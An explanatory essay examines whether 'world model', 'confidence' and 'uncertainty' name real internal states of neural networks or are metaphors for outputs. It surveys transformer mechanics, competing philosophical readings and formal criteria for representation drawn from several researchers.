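# Do "world model", "confidence" and "uncertainty" name real internal states of neural networks?

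## What the words can mean and what a network contains

Researchers describe neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind most current AI, with the terms "world model", "confidence" and "uncertainty". All three come from talk about minds, since a person can have a picture of how things work and feel sure or unsure of an answer. Applied to a network, such a term may name a quantity that the network computes internally and then uses. It may also be shorthand for the network's outputs, such as the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words, or a pattern in its answers. "The model is confident" can be true in one sense and false in the other, and researchers often don't say which they mean.

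### From tokens to probabilities

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. These models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model's whole output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary that the token comes next. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates how this produces text with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The model outputs its probabilities, and the software uses them to draw one token at random, perhaps "David". The software then appends "David" to the question and runs the model again on the longer text, and the next token drawn may be "Fincher". A long answer takes many repetitions of this process.

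Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that stacks many similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a series of additions. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the information gathered at each token. Both blocks add their results to a running vector at that token's position, called the residual stream, which every later layer reads. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into raw scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Because the blocks only add to the residual stream, each logit is a sum of contributions from separate components, and researchers can work out which components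 raised a given token's score.

Engineers set the weights, the fixed numbers in these matrices, by training the network. They run it on enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights step by step to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody specifies what the network should compute between input and output. If it develops a model of the world or an estimate of its own reliability, it does so because that helped with prediction.

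A network's weights are fixed after training, but its activations change with each input. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from tokens to logits, including the contents of the residual stream. A claim that a network is in some internal state while it answers a question is therefore a claim about activations. Ferrando and colleagues use "activations" and "representations" interchangeably, which is convenient but can mislead, because calling a vector a representation does not show that it represents anything.

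The last step, softmax, turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. A setting, the temperature *T*, divides the logits beforehand. For a token with logit z_i:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the network computes logits of 2, 1 and 0 for them.

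| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Quentin | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Sofia | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At temperature 1, the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "David" gets a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about two thirds. At temperature 2, the logits are divided by 2 to give 1, 0.5 and 0 before the same operation, and the probability of "David" drops to about half. The network's weights, activations, logits and ranking of the tokens are the same in both cases, and only the temperature, which a user controls, has changed.

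### Three uses of "world model"

The idea of a world model predates AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head can try out alternatives before it acts. He defined a model as a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It combines oscillations of different frequencies, as the tides do, so its output follows the water level. A printed tide table gives the same heights, but it isn't a model in this sense because nothing in it combines oscillations.

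Programmers wrote models of this sort by hand for early AI programs. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts how SHRDLU used one in the late 1960s to answer questions about toy blocks, and how the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on the approach by the late 1980s because, he argued, "the world is its own best model". Deep learning revived the idea, with networks that learn the model from data.

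Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built the system that made the phrase "world model" popular. Their agent, which learns to drive in a car-racing game, has three parts. One network compresses each video frame into a code of 32 numbers. A second uses that code, the action just chosen and its own memory of the past to predict a probability distribution over the next code. The third, a small controller with 867 parameters, picks the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the first two networks, which together make up the "world model", on 10,000 runs of random driving with no information about the score. The controller averaged 632 points and wobbled in the bends when it received only the compressed frame. When it also received the predictor's memory, it averaged 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. In a second game, about dodging fireballs, they trained the controller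 entirely inside the predictor's output, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game.

Here "world model" means a component that designers build to predict what follows from an action, so its location is known. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, the narrow definition is a learned function from the present state and action to the next state, together with a predictor of reward (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). Companies now use the phrase for a growing family of products. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest as real-time interactive world simulation, while Runway's *Praxis-1* is a "world action model" that controls real robots. *世界模型* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*), reports that AMI Labs' H-JEPA raised the success rate for planning in simulated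 mazes from 18% to 73%.

Calling a system a world model does not settle what it contains. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from a company that builds them, sorts the products by whether they output pixels, physical states or actions. It places Google's Genie 3 among the systems that output pixels and have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. A city generated by such a system may look flawless from a simulated drone but become incoherent when a user tries to drive through it. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), by contrast, defines a world model as a system that "builds an internal representation of an environment" and uses it to simulate events. Under that definition, calling GWM-1 a world model asserts that it has such a representation, which is what someone studying its activations would want to test.

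The dispute about language models uses "world model" in a different sense. Developers don't build a world-model component into a chatbot, so the question is whether training on text produces a representation of the things the text is about. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, work out a formal definition along these lines and note that Ha and Schmidhuber's networks need not contain a world model in their sense. The driving scores are consistent with this. They show that the predictor's memory held something useful to the controller, but not whether it was the shape of the track or some cruder cue.

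Li and colleagues discuss a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, as well as the best purpose-built systems of the day did. In Li and colleagues' terms, this neuron models a very small piece of the world, the writer's mood. They also mention a later paper that questioned what part the neuron plays in the network's predictions. A neuron's activation can carry information about the world even if the rest of the network makes little use of it.

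Such representations can also vary in richness. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as an example. The lowest level is a table of memorised answers. Above it, a map shows where the planets are, an orrery (a clockwork model with moving planets) shows where they will be, and a simulator can also show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Finding a map in a network therefore doesn't show that the network contains a simulator.

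In its weakest sense, "world model" means only that a system behaves as if it had one. Li and colleagues reject this use because it would cover a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a stored table. Calling that table a model of the game seems unhelpful to them. Craik would presumably have agreed, since the table, like a printed list of tides, shares no working structure with what it predicts. The term "world model" on its own is best kept for the internal representation, with engineered systems and as-if behaviour explicitly labelled as such.

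### Three uses of "confidence"

"Confidence" most often means the probability of a token or an answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several versions, including a single token's probability, the likelihood of the whole sequence, and that likelihood adjusted for length. These can differ a good deal. If a model assigned "David" a probability of 0.60 and then "Fincher" 0.98, the answer "David Fincher" would score 0.79 by the average of the two and 0.59 by their product.

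All of these numbers come from the output distribution, though their names can suggest otherwise. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) contrasts the confidence stated in models' responses with the models' "internal confidence", which it calculates as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Activations affect this number only through the final output. It is easy to slip into calling output values confidence, and even Li and colleagues, in a paper devoted to careful definitions, describe the outputs of a network that recognises handwritten digits as "the space of confidences for each digit".

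Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, such as "75%" or "almost certain". The model produces these tokens like any others, and they need not match the probabilities it gave to the answer. Researchers disagree about which of the two better predicts whether the answer is correct. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* attributes part of this disagreement to method, because the measurement method can change which one predicts better even when the answers stay the same.

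Finally, "confidence" can mean an estimate, held in the activations, of whether the answer is right. This would be the closest to what the word means for a person, and it is the hardest to establish. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a distinction from psychology. On a first-order account, the model's stated confidence is a readout of the same signal that chose the answer, its token probabilities. On a second-order account, the model evaluates the answer separately. Only a system with a separate evaluation can detect its own mistake after it has committed to an answer.

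Some evidence suggests that language models have an internal quantity that carries more information than either their stated confidence or their output-based confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations just before the answer predicted both measures, and that neither measure added much to what the activations already supplied. But the activations separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly, about as well as the output-based score did, so an internal estimate of being right may exist but be a poor one.

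The meaning of "uncertainty" shifts in much the same way. Ha and Schmidhuber adjust a temperature "to control model uncertainty", where the word can only mean the spread of the predicted distribution, because a person sets it by hand. Elsewhere it means the model's lack of knowledge.

### Three readings

The sentence "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed Fight Club" can be read in three ways. On the output reading, it reports only the probability of an output. One procedure that Keeling and Street describe is to give the model the statement, ask "True or False?", and look up the probability of "True", which here would be 0.75. On the internal-state reading, the sentence means that the model's activations carry an estimate of how likely the claim is, and that later computation uses this estimate, for instance to determine whether the answer is hedged. On the interpretive reading,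 the sentence is true if treating the model as 75% confident predicts its behavior well, such as when it will hedge, decline or switch answers under pressure, whatever mechanism produces that behavior. Economists have long treated people similarly when they derive degrees of belief from choices and make no claim about what is in the head.

The readings can lead to different conclusions about the same system. If "True" and "False" share all the probability, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of 0.75 to 0.63. The model is then less confident on the output reading, although an estimate in its activations would be unchanged.

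Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to language models mostly mean it literally. Whether the models have credences is a separate question. Keeling and Street find it plausible that they do, but consider the evidence inconclusive.

How a user interprets "confidence" affects how well they can judge whether to trust an answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A user who takes the stated figure as the model's confidence therefore learns almost nothing from it. A measure of the spread of the model's output distribution, available from the same computation, is substantially better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

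Honesty depends even more on the reading, because a report can be honest only if there is something for it to match. Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and her co-authors, who point out that a model could give well-calibrated figures, with 80% of its "80%" claims true, "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". If confidence consists only in giving such figures, a model that imitates in this way has confidence in the full sense. But if confidence is an internal state, the model's words may not match it, so even a well-calibrated model could misreport its own confidence.

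Whether a network has a "world model" matters in practice for generalisation, meaning performance on cases unlike those in training. Mitchell recalls a network that classified photographs of skin lesions well when they resembled its training images. It had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, because training images with rulers usually showed malignant lesions. Another network played the video game Breakout with apparent skill, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A network that represented the paddle and the ball as objects should have coped with the change. Its scores on the original game could not have revealed this weakness.

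## The argument that these words are metaphors, and the replies

The argument that all three words are metaphors rests on four claims. First, engineers train a language model only to predict the next token. Second, statistical patterns in text could produce the behaviour that people describe as knowing or doubting. Third, the words come from psychology, where they describe creatures with minds. Fourth, researchers who name a mechanism after the ability it is meant to explain assume what they need to show. If the argument is right, "the model is unsure" is like "the sea is angry", a convenient description of something that has no such state.

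These steps can support the weak conclusion that the mere use of a word like "confidence" gives no reason to believe in an internal state, or the strong conclusion that no such state exists. It is easy to infer the second from the first, and most of the replies criticize that inference.

### What the training objective settles

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, quote a typical version of the first step from the ethicist David Leslie, who holds that language models combine symbols according to how often they occur together and therefore lack any grasp of meaning. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple objective does not imply simple processing. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The analogy shows that one can't infer the mechanism from the objective, but showing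 that a network has developed a world model takes evidence about networks. As one piece of such evidence, they cite a study in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and traced its computation. The model first arrived at Texas and then went from Texas to Austin, although the objective of predicting the next word doesn't specify that intermediate step.

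The best-known phrasing of the sceptical view comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and her co-authors, which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, finds this description ambiguous. If it describes only the task, it is true of every language model and leaves open how the model performs it. It could also mean that the model draws its continuations from a stored table of word combinations, which could turn out to be false.

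The premise that a chatbot "only predicts tokens" is also incomplete, because developers train chatbots further after the prediction stage, for instance on human ratings of their answers. The phrase describes the form of a chatbot's output better than its training. This further training gives little support to the literal reading, though, because raters see only the wording of an answer, and a chatbot can learn suitably cautious wording without estimating how reliable its answers are.

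Goldstein and Levinstein concede in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the prediction stage of training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. A model might still come to do so because it improves prediction. They also argue that training counts in favour of representation, because on one family of theories a state represents something only if a selection process shaped it to carry that information, and they think training is such a process. The first step is therefore invalid, because the prediction objective does not determine whether a model represents the world.

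### Whether statistical patterns are enough

The second step offers a rival explanation of a model's success. Keeling and Street discuss a model that moves through a simulated environment by commands such as "move left" and then describes the layout. They think it is too hasty to infer from its success that the model has degrees of confidence about where things are, because it may have registered patterns in language that are enough to predict words in spatial tasks.

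This is correct as a point about behaviour. Yetman's example is Maha, who is driving home from work when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead past the school. We can't tell which from her arrival alone. But saying that statistical patterns could explain the behaviour is a weak claim, and how well they explain it depends on what "statistical patterns" means.

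Its most definite version is a look-up table, which stores inputs with their outputs and retrieves them. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so a model that worked this way should fail on new cases. Yetman compares this prediction with the results of a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours outside that part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. They then rotated the colour space, so that every code had a different name but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. These false pairings are unlikely to have been in the training data, yet the model scored 36%.

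A representation of how the colours relate to one another can explain that result, but it is hard to explain by memorised pairs. The scores are low, perhaps partly because the strict marking counted "wine" as wrong for "dark red". The result concerns relations between colour names, which a model can learn from text.

Sceptics can also compare a network to a fuzzy table that groups similar inputs. A translation program that had never encountered "kitty" could group it with "kitten", because the two words share letter pairs, and output *chaton*. The writer Ted Chiang has compared chatbots to a blurry, compressed image of the web. Yetman replies that the groups in the fuzzy table are already stored representations of features of the input, and that compression is one way representations form. But if grouping words by their spelling is enough, a model can have representations without representing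 anything in the world. Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only text.

Melanie Mitchell's objection is harder to answer in this way. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she concludes that there is not yet strong evidence that language models have abstract world models. By her standard, a world model must capture causes in a compressed form that the system can use easily, which takes more than a large set of statistical associations. A small network trained on the board game Othello met part of this standard, since its internal record of the board affected its moves. But a later study suggested that the network built this record from many local rules, some of them unreliable. Mitchell compares such a "bag of heuristics" to Ptolemy's epicycles, the combinations of circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. The network's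 rules give mostly accurate predictions, but they would not transfer easily to a larger board.

A network with billions of parameters can hold an enormous number of such rules. It may behave as if it had a world model until a sufficiently new situation arises. Mitchell thinks that people use heuristics too, but that limits on memory, speed and energy force them to form abstractions as well. A very large network is under less pressure to form them.

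Mitchell doubts that the network's internal representation is abstract, but she does not deny that there is one. A set of rules that works out the state of a board, which the network then uses to choose a move, is still an internal representation, though a clumsy one. A network that fails her test can therefore literally have a "world model" in the minimal sense. How far a rule must generalise before it counts as more than a trick is also partly a matter of choice. Yetman gives the example of BERT, an early language model that treated a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. The rule worked on the common test sets but failed on one that researchers had built to expose it.

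So the second step is sound as a warning about behaviour, but whether such patterns are the real explanation is an empirical question. Mitchell was judging the evidence available in early 2025, and further evidence can change that verdict.

### Borrowed words and what researchers mean by them

The fact that a word was borrowed from psychology does little to show that its technical use is a metaphor. Physicists took "force" and "work" from talk about human effort and gave them new definitions, and "a force of ten newtons" is now understood literally. "Uncertainty" has long had a statistical sense that involves no mind. Whether the AI terms are metaphors depends on whether researchers have redefined them or kept their psychological meanings.

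Keeling and Street argue that researchers mostly use "confidence" literally. Researchers' statements about a model's confidence look like descriptions of fact, and researchers support them with measurements, which would be odd if the statements could not be true or false. Keeling and Street also consider the two most obvious non-literal paraphrases and reject both.

In the first paraphrase, "confidence" is shorthand for the probability of the next token. This fits the claim that a model is confident that "mat" comes after "The cat sat on the", but researchers also describe models as confident about who directed a film or whether an inference is valid, and those are not claims about which token comes next.

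On the second paraphrase, researchers only want useful numbers. An engineer who wants to flag unreliable answers needs a signal that matches the error rate, whether or not it reflects anything the model believes. Keeling and Street reply that this does not fit researchers' stated aims. Many researchers want honest systems, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. This distinction would be pointless if they cared only about the numbers.

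Keeling and Street also rule out a less demanding literal reading, on which a credence is a summary of an agent's choices, as in much of economics. Researchers who meant that would test whether a model chooses consistently between options. But researchers ask the model how sure it is, or count how often it repeats an answer, hoping to learn about its processing. Keeling and Street conclude that researchers mean the same kind of state that people have, with the same role in causing behaviour, though realised in a computer.

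Using these words literally makes the researchers' claims harder to defend, because the claims can then be false, not just unhelpful as a metaphor might be. If language models have no credences, every literal attribution of credence to them is false, however careful the measurement behind it.

Keeling and Street think the evidence that models have credences is suggestive at best. They set aside models' self-reports, because a system trained to mimic human language would produce talk of being sure or unsure whether or not it had credences. They give more weight to probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the activations carry some information about truth. But the state that carries it need not be a belief. A probe would work equally well if a model had desires whose strength happened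 to correlate with the truth of statements. A credence also needs a degree attached to a particular claim, which a true-or-false signal does not provide. They also doubt that the usual measurements would track credences even if models had them.

The argument about meaning is persuasive for research on honesty, where its best quotations come from, but less so for work that defines confidence by a formula. The study of small vision-language models computed "internal confidence" as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and its results hold whether or not the models have mental states. Keeling and Street allow for such exceptions. The third step therefore applies to some papers and not others, and a reader has to check what the authors measured and what they inferred from it.

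### Names that assume their conclusion

The fourth step goes back to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) of "wishful mnemonics", the habit of giving parts of a program names that assume they work as intended. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as typical labels. Calling a routine UNDERSTAND does not show that it understands anything. McDermott suggested renaming it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understands.

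The test works well on current research. Suppose a paper defines a model's "confidence" as an average of token probabilities and reports that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. That finding would still hold if the quantity were called G0034. The further claim that the model senses when it is right would need a separate argument, and readers might not notice the argument was missing if the quantity were called "confidence". The same applies to the label "world model" for Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent.

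Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) updated the complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which lists misuse of language among four bad habits they saw spreading in the field. One form is the "suggestive definition", a new technical term whose everyday meaning implies things that nobody has argued for. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises one of their worries with the phrase "reading comprehension", which once named a grand challenge for AI and came to mean a score on particular datasets. A high score could then pass for progress on the original challenge. Lipton and Steinhardt also warn of "suitcase words", which have several meanings at once, and "uncertainty" is a good candidate.

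This step is logically sound, but it supports only the weak conclusion. A name is not evidence for or against what it implies. If G0034 turned out to implement some part of understanding, the label UNDERSTAND would have been correct, though premature.

The word "representation" needs the same scrutiny, because the claim that a network has a world model depends on it. Engineers use the word for any internal encoding that a model can operate on. Landau and Keren accept this usage in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, but they object when researchers use evidence about encodings to support claims about what a model represents.

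Their main example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as models grow larger and better, their internal encodings become more alike, even between image models and text models, because all of them approach the structure of the same reality. To test this, researchers record how similar one network's activations are for every pair of inputs in a set. They do the same for a second network and measure how well the two sets of similarities agree. High agreement shows that the networks arrange the inputs alike, but it does not show what any of the activations stand for.

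Landau and Keren explain the gap with the "disjunction problem", which comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and could never be mistaken. Yet the person seems to have mistaken a horse for a dog. Correlation alone therefore cannot determine which of its causes a state represents. The same problem applies to an activation that rises when a language model is about to answer wrongly, since it might also rise with rare words or long questions. Calling the activation uncertainty requires a reason to prefer that description to the others.

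This difficulty also arises in practice. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 study by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, who proved that accidental correlations between activations and other properties multiply as models grow. After they corrected for these correlations, many of the reported similarities between networks disappeared, but the more local ones remained.

None of this rules out the stronger use of "representation". Landau and Keren say that to justify it, researchers would have to identify the particular states that carry the content, show how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace what they cause inside the model. Yetman believes that existing experiments already go a long way towards this, as do Goldstein and Levinstein, who argue that language models satisfy five conditions from rival philosophical theories, including that a state carries information and that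 it affects behaviour. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Landau and Keren object to inferring content from similarity, and an experiment that alters a state and observes the consequences does not rely on that inference.

### Text, the world and the use of words

A more radical objection accepts that language models represent something but denies that they represent the world. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on how philosophers of science treat maps and equations to ask what makes something a model of one thing and not another. The user's intention cannot decide this, because a map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon when a confused tourist uses it in Brussels. Ruyant holds that it depends on norms of proper use, which the makers and established practice set. By that standard, a language model represents a class of appropriate text, the continuations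 that would be fitting given the data its makers chose and the later training they gave it. On this view, a chat with the model is a fiction in which the user imagines a conversation, and it is misuse to take the answers as an informed speaker's account of the world.

Ruyant gives three reasons, which he calls debatable, for denying that the outputs represent the world directly. First, many tokens are fragments that stand for nothing in the world, such as "und", "es" and "ired" when a model splits "undesired". Second, the training data are texts and include no direct measurements of anything else. Third, the makers call their products language models.

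Each of these arguments has an answer. Single letters don't stand for things either, yet sentences made of letters describe the world. A transformer also combines information from its tokens as it processes them. Data can carry information about more than their immediate source. Yetman notes that cells early in the visual system respond directly to patterns of stimulation on the retina, but the brain uses their signals as information about objects. McDermott's rule also applies to the makers' choice of name, because it covers modest names as much as grand ones.

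Ruyant also addresses a different question. If developers and users agreed tomorrow to treat a language model as an encyclopedia, the norms for its use would change. On Ruyant's account, what the model represents would then change too, even though its weights and activations stayed the same. But whether an activation tracks the position of a city or the state of a game cannot depend on such an agreement. One can therefore accept Ruyant's view of what chatbots are properly for and still find that their activations carry information about the world and that the chatbots use it.

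In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) goes further, arguing that no internal model could supply meaning because "a world model is a representation without a practice". The argument draws on Wittgenstein, who distinguished following a rule from producing behaviour that fits it. Someone following a rule can make a mistake, and what counts as a mistake depends on a community that corrects its members. The philosopher Robert Brandom added that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others may challenge and the speaker must defend. Fenoglio argues that language models produce sentences but only people keep track of commitments and hold one another to them, so a richer internal model would just be a more elaborate object for people to interpret. Fenoglio applies this even to systems that learn to ignore irrelevant detail, arguing that their designers decide what counts as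 relevant when they choose the objective.

Fenoglio presents the point as conceptual, so gains in capability, behavioural tests and other experiments could not refute it. This also means that the argument cannot contradict experimental results. Fenoglio accepts that better internal representations may improve prediction and control, and that a system may model parts of its own operation. Using "world model" to name an internal state requires no more than this.

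Animals pose a difficulty for those who want to withhold the word "representation" altogether. Yetman borrows the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. Representations of the goal and the surrounding space explain this far more simply than a separate physical account of each route would. It would be strange to deny that squirrels have such representations just because they do not hold each other to commitments.

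The objection is stronger against "confidence", because someone who says "I'm confident" vouches for a claim and can be blamed if it turns out to be false. If Fenoglio is right, a model that outputs "90% confident" isn't vouching for anything, even when the figure comes from an accurate internal estimate.

### A middle position

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between treating beliefs as literal inner states and treating them as mere figures of speech. He argued that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is more compact than a point-by-point listing. An image of black bars sprinkled with random specks contains a real pattern, since "bars, with these exceptions" takes less space than a list of every dot. Dennett thought that beliefs are real in a similar way. Attributing beliefs and desires to people lets us predict what they will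 do without tracking their neurons, and the predictions are good enough that we accept some errors. The brain need not contain a separate state for each belief. In earlier work, he described how the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful to an opponent, although no line of the rival program contained such a rule.

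On the interpretive reading, "the model is unsure of its answer" is correct if it predicts a range of behaviour better than a simpler description does. If it predicts nothing beyond what the token probability behind it predicts, it is only another name for that probability. The middle position therefore lets researchers test whether the words are just metaphors, separately for each model and each kind of question.

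Goldstein and Levinstein apply views of this kind, which philosophers call interpretationism, to the broader question of whether chatbots have beliefs and desires. They think the crucial issue is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Stability also matters for confidence, because if a small change of wording turns a firm answer into a hesitant one, calling the chatbot "unsure" does little to predict what it will do in the next conversation.

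A weakness of Dennett's approach is that we cannot tell from a real pattern in behaviour how the system produces it. The stored table of tic-tac-toe positions that Li and colleagues refused to call a world model would count as one under this approach, because "it knows the rules" predicts its answers perfectly. This may not matter to someone who only needs to predict a system, but anyone who wants to know whether it will handle a board that is not in the table has to find out what is inside it.

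## Criteria for saying that an internal state exists

Before researchers can test whether a network contains a world model or a degree of confidence, they have to decide what would count as one. The choice of criteria matters because a network computes thousands of activations for every token, and some combination of them will probably match some simple fact about the world by chance. Li and colleagues offer a formal definition of world models. Philosophers have developed criteria for representations and beliefs in general, which are more directly relevant to confidence.

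### The definition of a world model

Li and colleagues start with a world W, which can be anything that produces data. An observation function α turns the world into the network's input X, as a camera turns a living room into an image for a robot vacuum cleaner. From X the network computes an output Y, here the commands to the robot's motors. Li and colleagues cut this computation at some layer. The part before the cut, f₁, takes the input to the activations Z at that layer, and the part after it, f₂, takes those activations to the output:

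W —α→ X —f₁→ Z —f₂→ Y

The world model M is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. Two more functions lead to it. One, φ, goes straight from the world to the correct description. The other, g, reads the description from the activations. The layer contains a world model if both routes give the same result:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

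One can find the robot's position by looking at the room, or by running the network on the camera image up to the chosen layer and applying the function g to the activations. If the two positions agree, that layer contains a model of where the robot is. In practice, approximate agreement is enough, because networks rarely compute anything perfectly. A loose match suggests that the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour and that rules of thumb explain the rest.

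The neuron that tracked the mood of Amazon reviewers fits the definition as follows.

| Part of the definition | The sentiment neuron |
|---|---|
| World W | The reviewers and their feelings |
| Observation α | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| Input X | The text of a review |
| Activations Z | The activations of the network's neurons |
| Output Y | The next character |
| Model M | The writer's sentiment |
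| φ | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| g | Reading off one particular neuron |

Nobody could write this W or this α as a formula, but the definition doesn't require one. It is enough that people can label the sentiment of a review.

The definition requires g to be simple. If g could be any function, a researcher could choose one that reconstructs the review from the activations and judges its sentiment from scratch. This would succeed even if the network had only copied the text from layer to layer. It would show that the network had preserved the information in the text, but not what the network had computed from it. Li and colleagues therefore fix a class of permitted functions in advance. The strictest class allows only reading a single neuron, and the most common one allows weighted sums of activations, known as linear functions.

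The function φ needs a similar limit. Otherwise a researcher could pick any g, define M as its output, and satisfy the equation automatically. Where the world has no mathematical description, Li and colleagues suggest allowing any φ that a person could understand, and they admit that this is vague.

### Ruling out trivial cases

Even a simple g can succeed without the network having produced the description, because the description may already be available in the input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the input X.

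It is hard to show that a network did more than pass on a pattern in its data. Tables that count how often words occur near one another already contain, in roughly linear form, relations such as that between a country and its capital, so a language model whose activations encode where cities are may only be reproducing such a pattern. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens provides another example. If a system has three changing quantities and an observer records only one number at each moment, seven successive readings are normally enough to reconstruct the system's full motion, up to a smooth distortion. A network trained on such readings could seem to have discovered the hidden quantities when they could already be recovered from the data.

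The description may also be available in the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative must represent sentiment before it gives its answer, so finding that representation is unsurprising. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if no simple function could compute it from the output, Y. In this sense, "emergent" does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training. The Amazon network only predicted characters, so the form of its task did not require a sentiment neuron.

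A world model that passes both tests may still have no effect on the network's output. For example, a layer could hold the model in one group of neurons while all later computation depends on another group. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

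Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" if it accounts for some aspect of the output, which researchers can test by changing the model. When the team that found the sentiment neuron fixed its activation at one value, the network wrote negative reviews, and at another value it wrote positive ones. The neuron affected the tone, though it did not determine the next character. Li and colleagues consider the later challenge to the neuron's role inconclusive.

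A world model may be "local", which means that it works only for some inputs. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas found that a language model tracked the state of a small, restricted world as it read descriptions of actions there. Nobody had evidence that the same representation did anything when the model read other text. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can expect from general-purpose systems. If so, the claim that a chatbot has a world model is incomplete until someone adds what it is a model of and which inputs it works for.

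Li and colleagues reject the program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions from a stored table because the debate is about how systems work, and especially whether their success could extend to new cases. Their formal conditions also rule it out, though they don't spell this out. If the program's internal state is a long row of switches, one for each stored sequence of moves, with only the matching switch on, then a weighted sum of the switches can give the contents of any square, so a simple g exists. But a square contains a cross exactly when the first player has moved there, which is just as easy to read from the list of moves. The position is therefore not learned. It isn't emergent either, because it is the program's output.

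### Using information and getting it wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, approaches the problem from the philosophy of cognitive science. She imagines that the language model BERT marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains this by suggesting BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some of BERT's activations represent parts of speech and can represent them incorrectly.

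Harding proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use this information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She calls these building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

A probe can test for information. Let P be the property and h the activations. The information they share is the uncertainty about P minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known:

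I(P; h) = H(P) − H(P | h)

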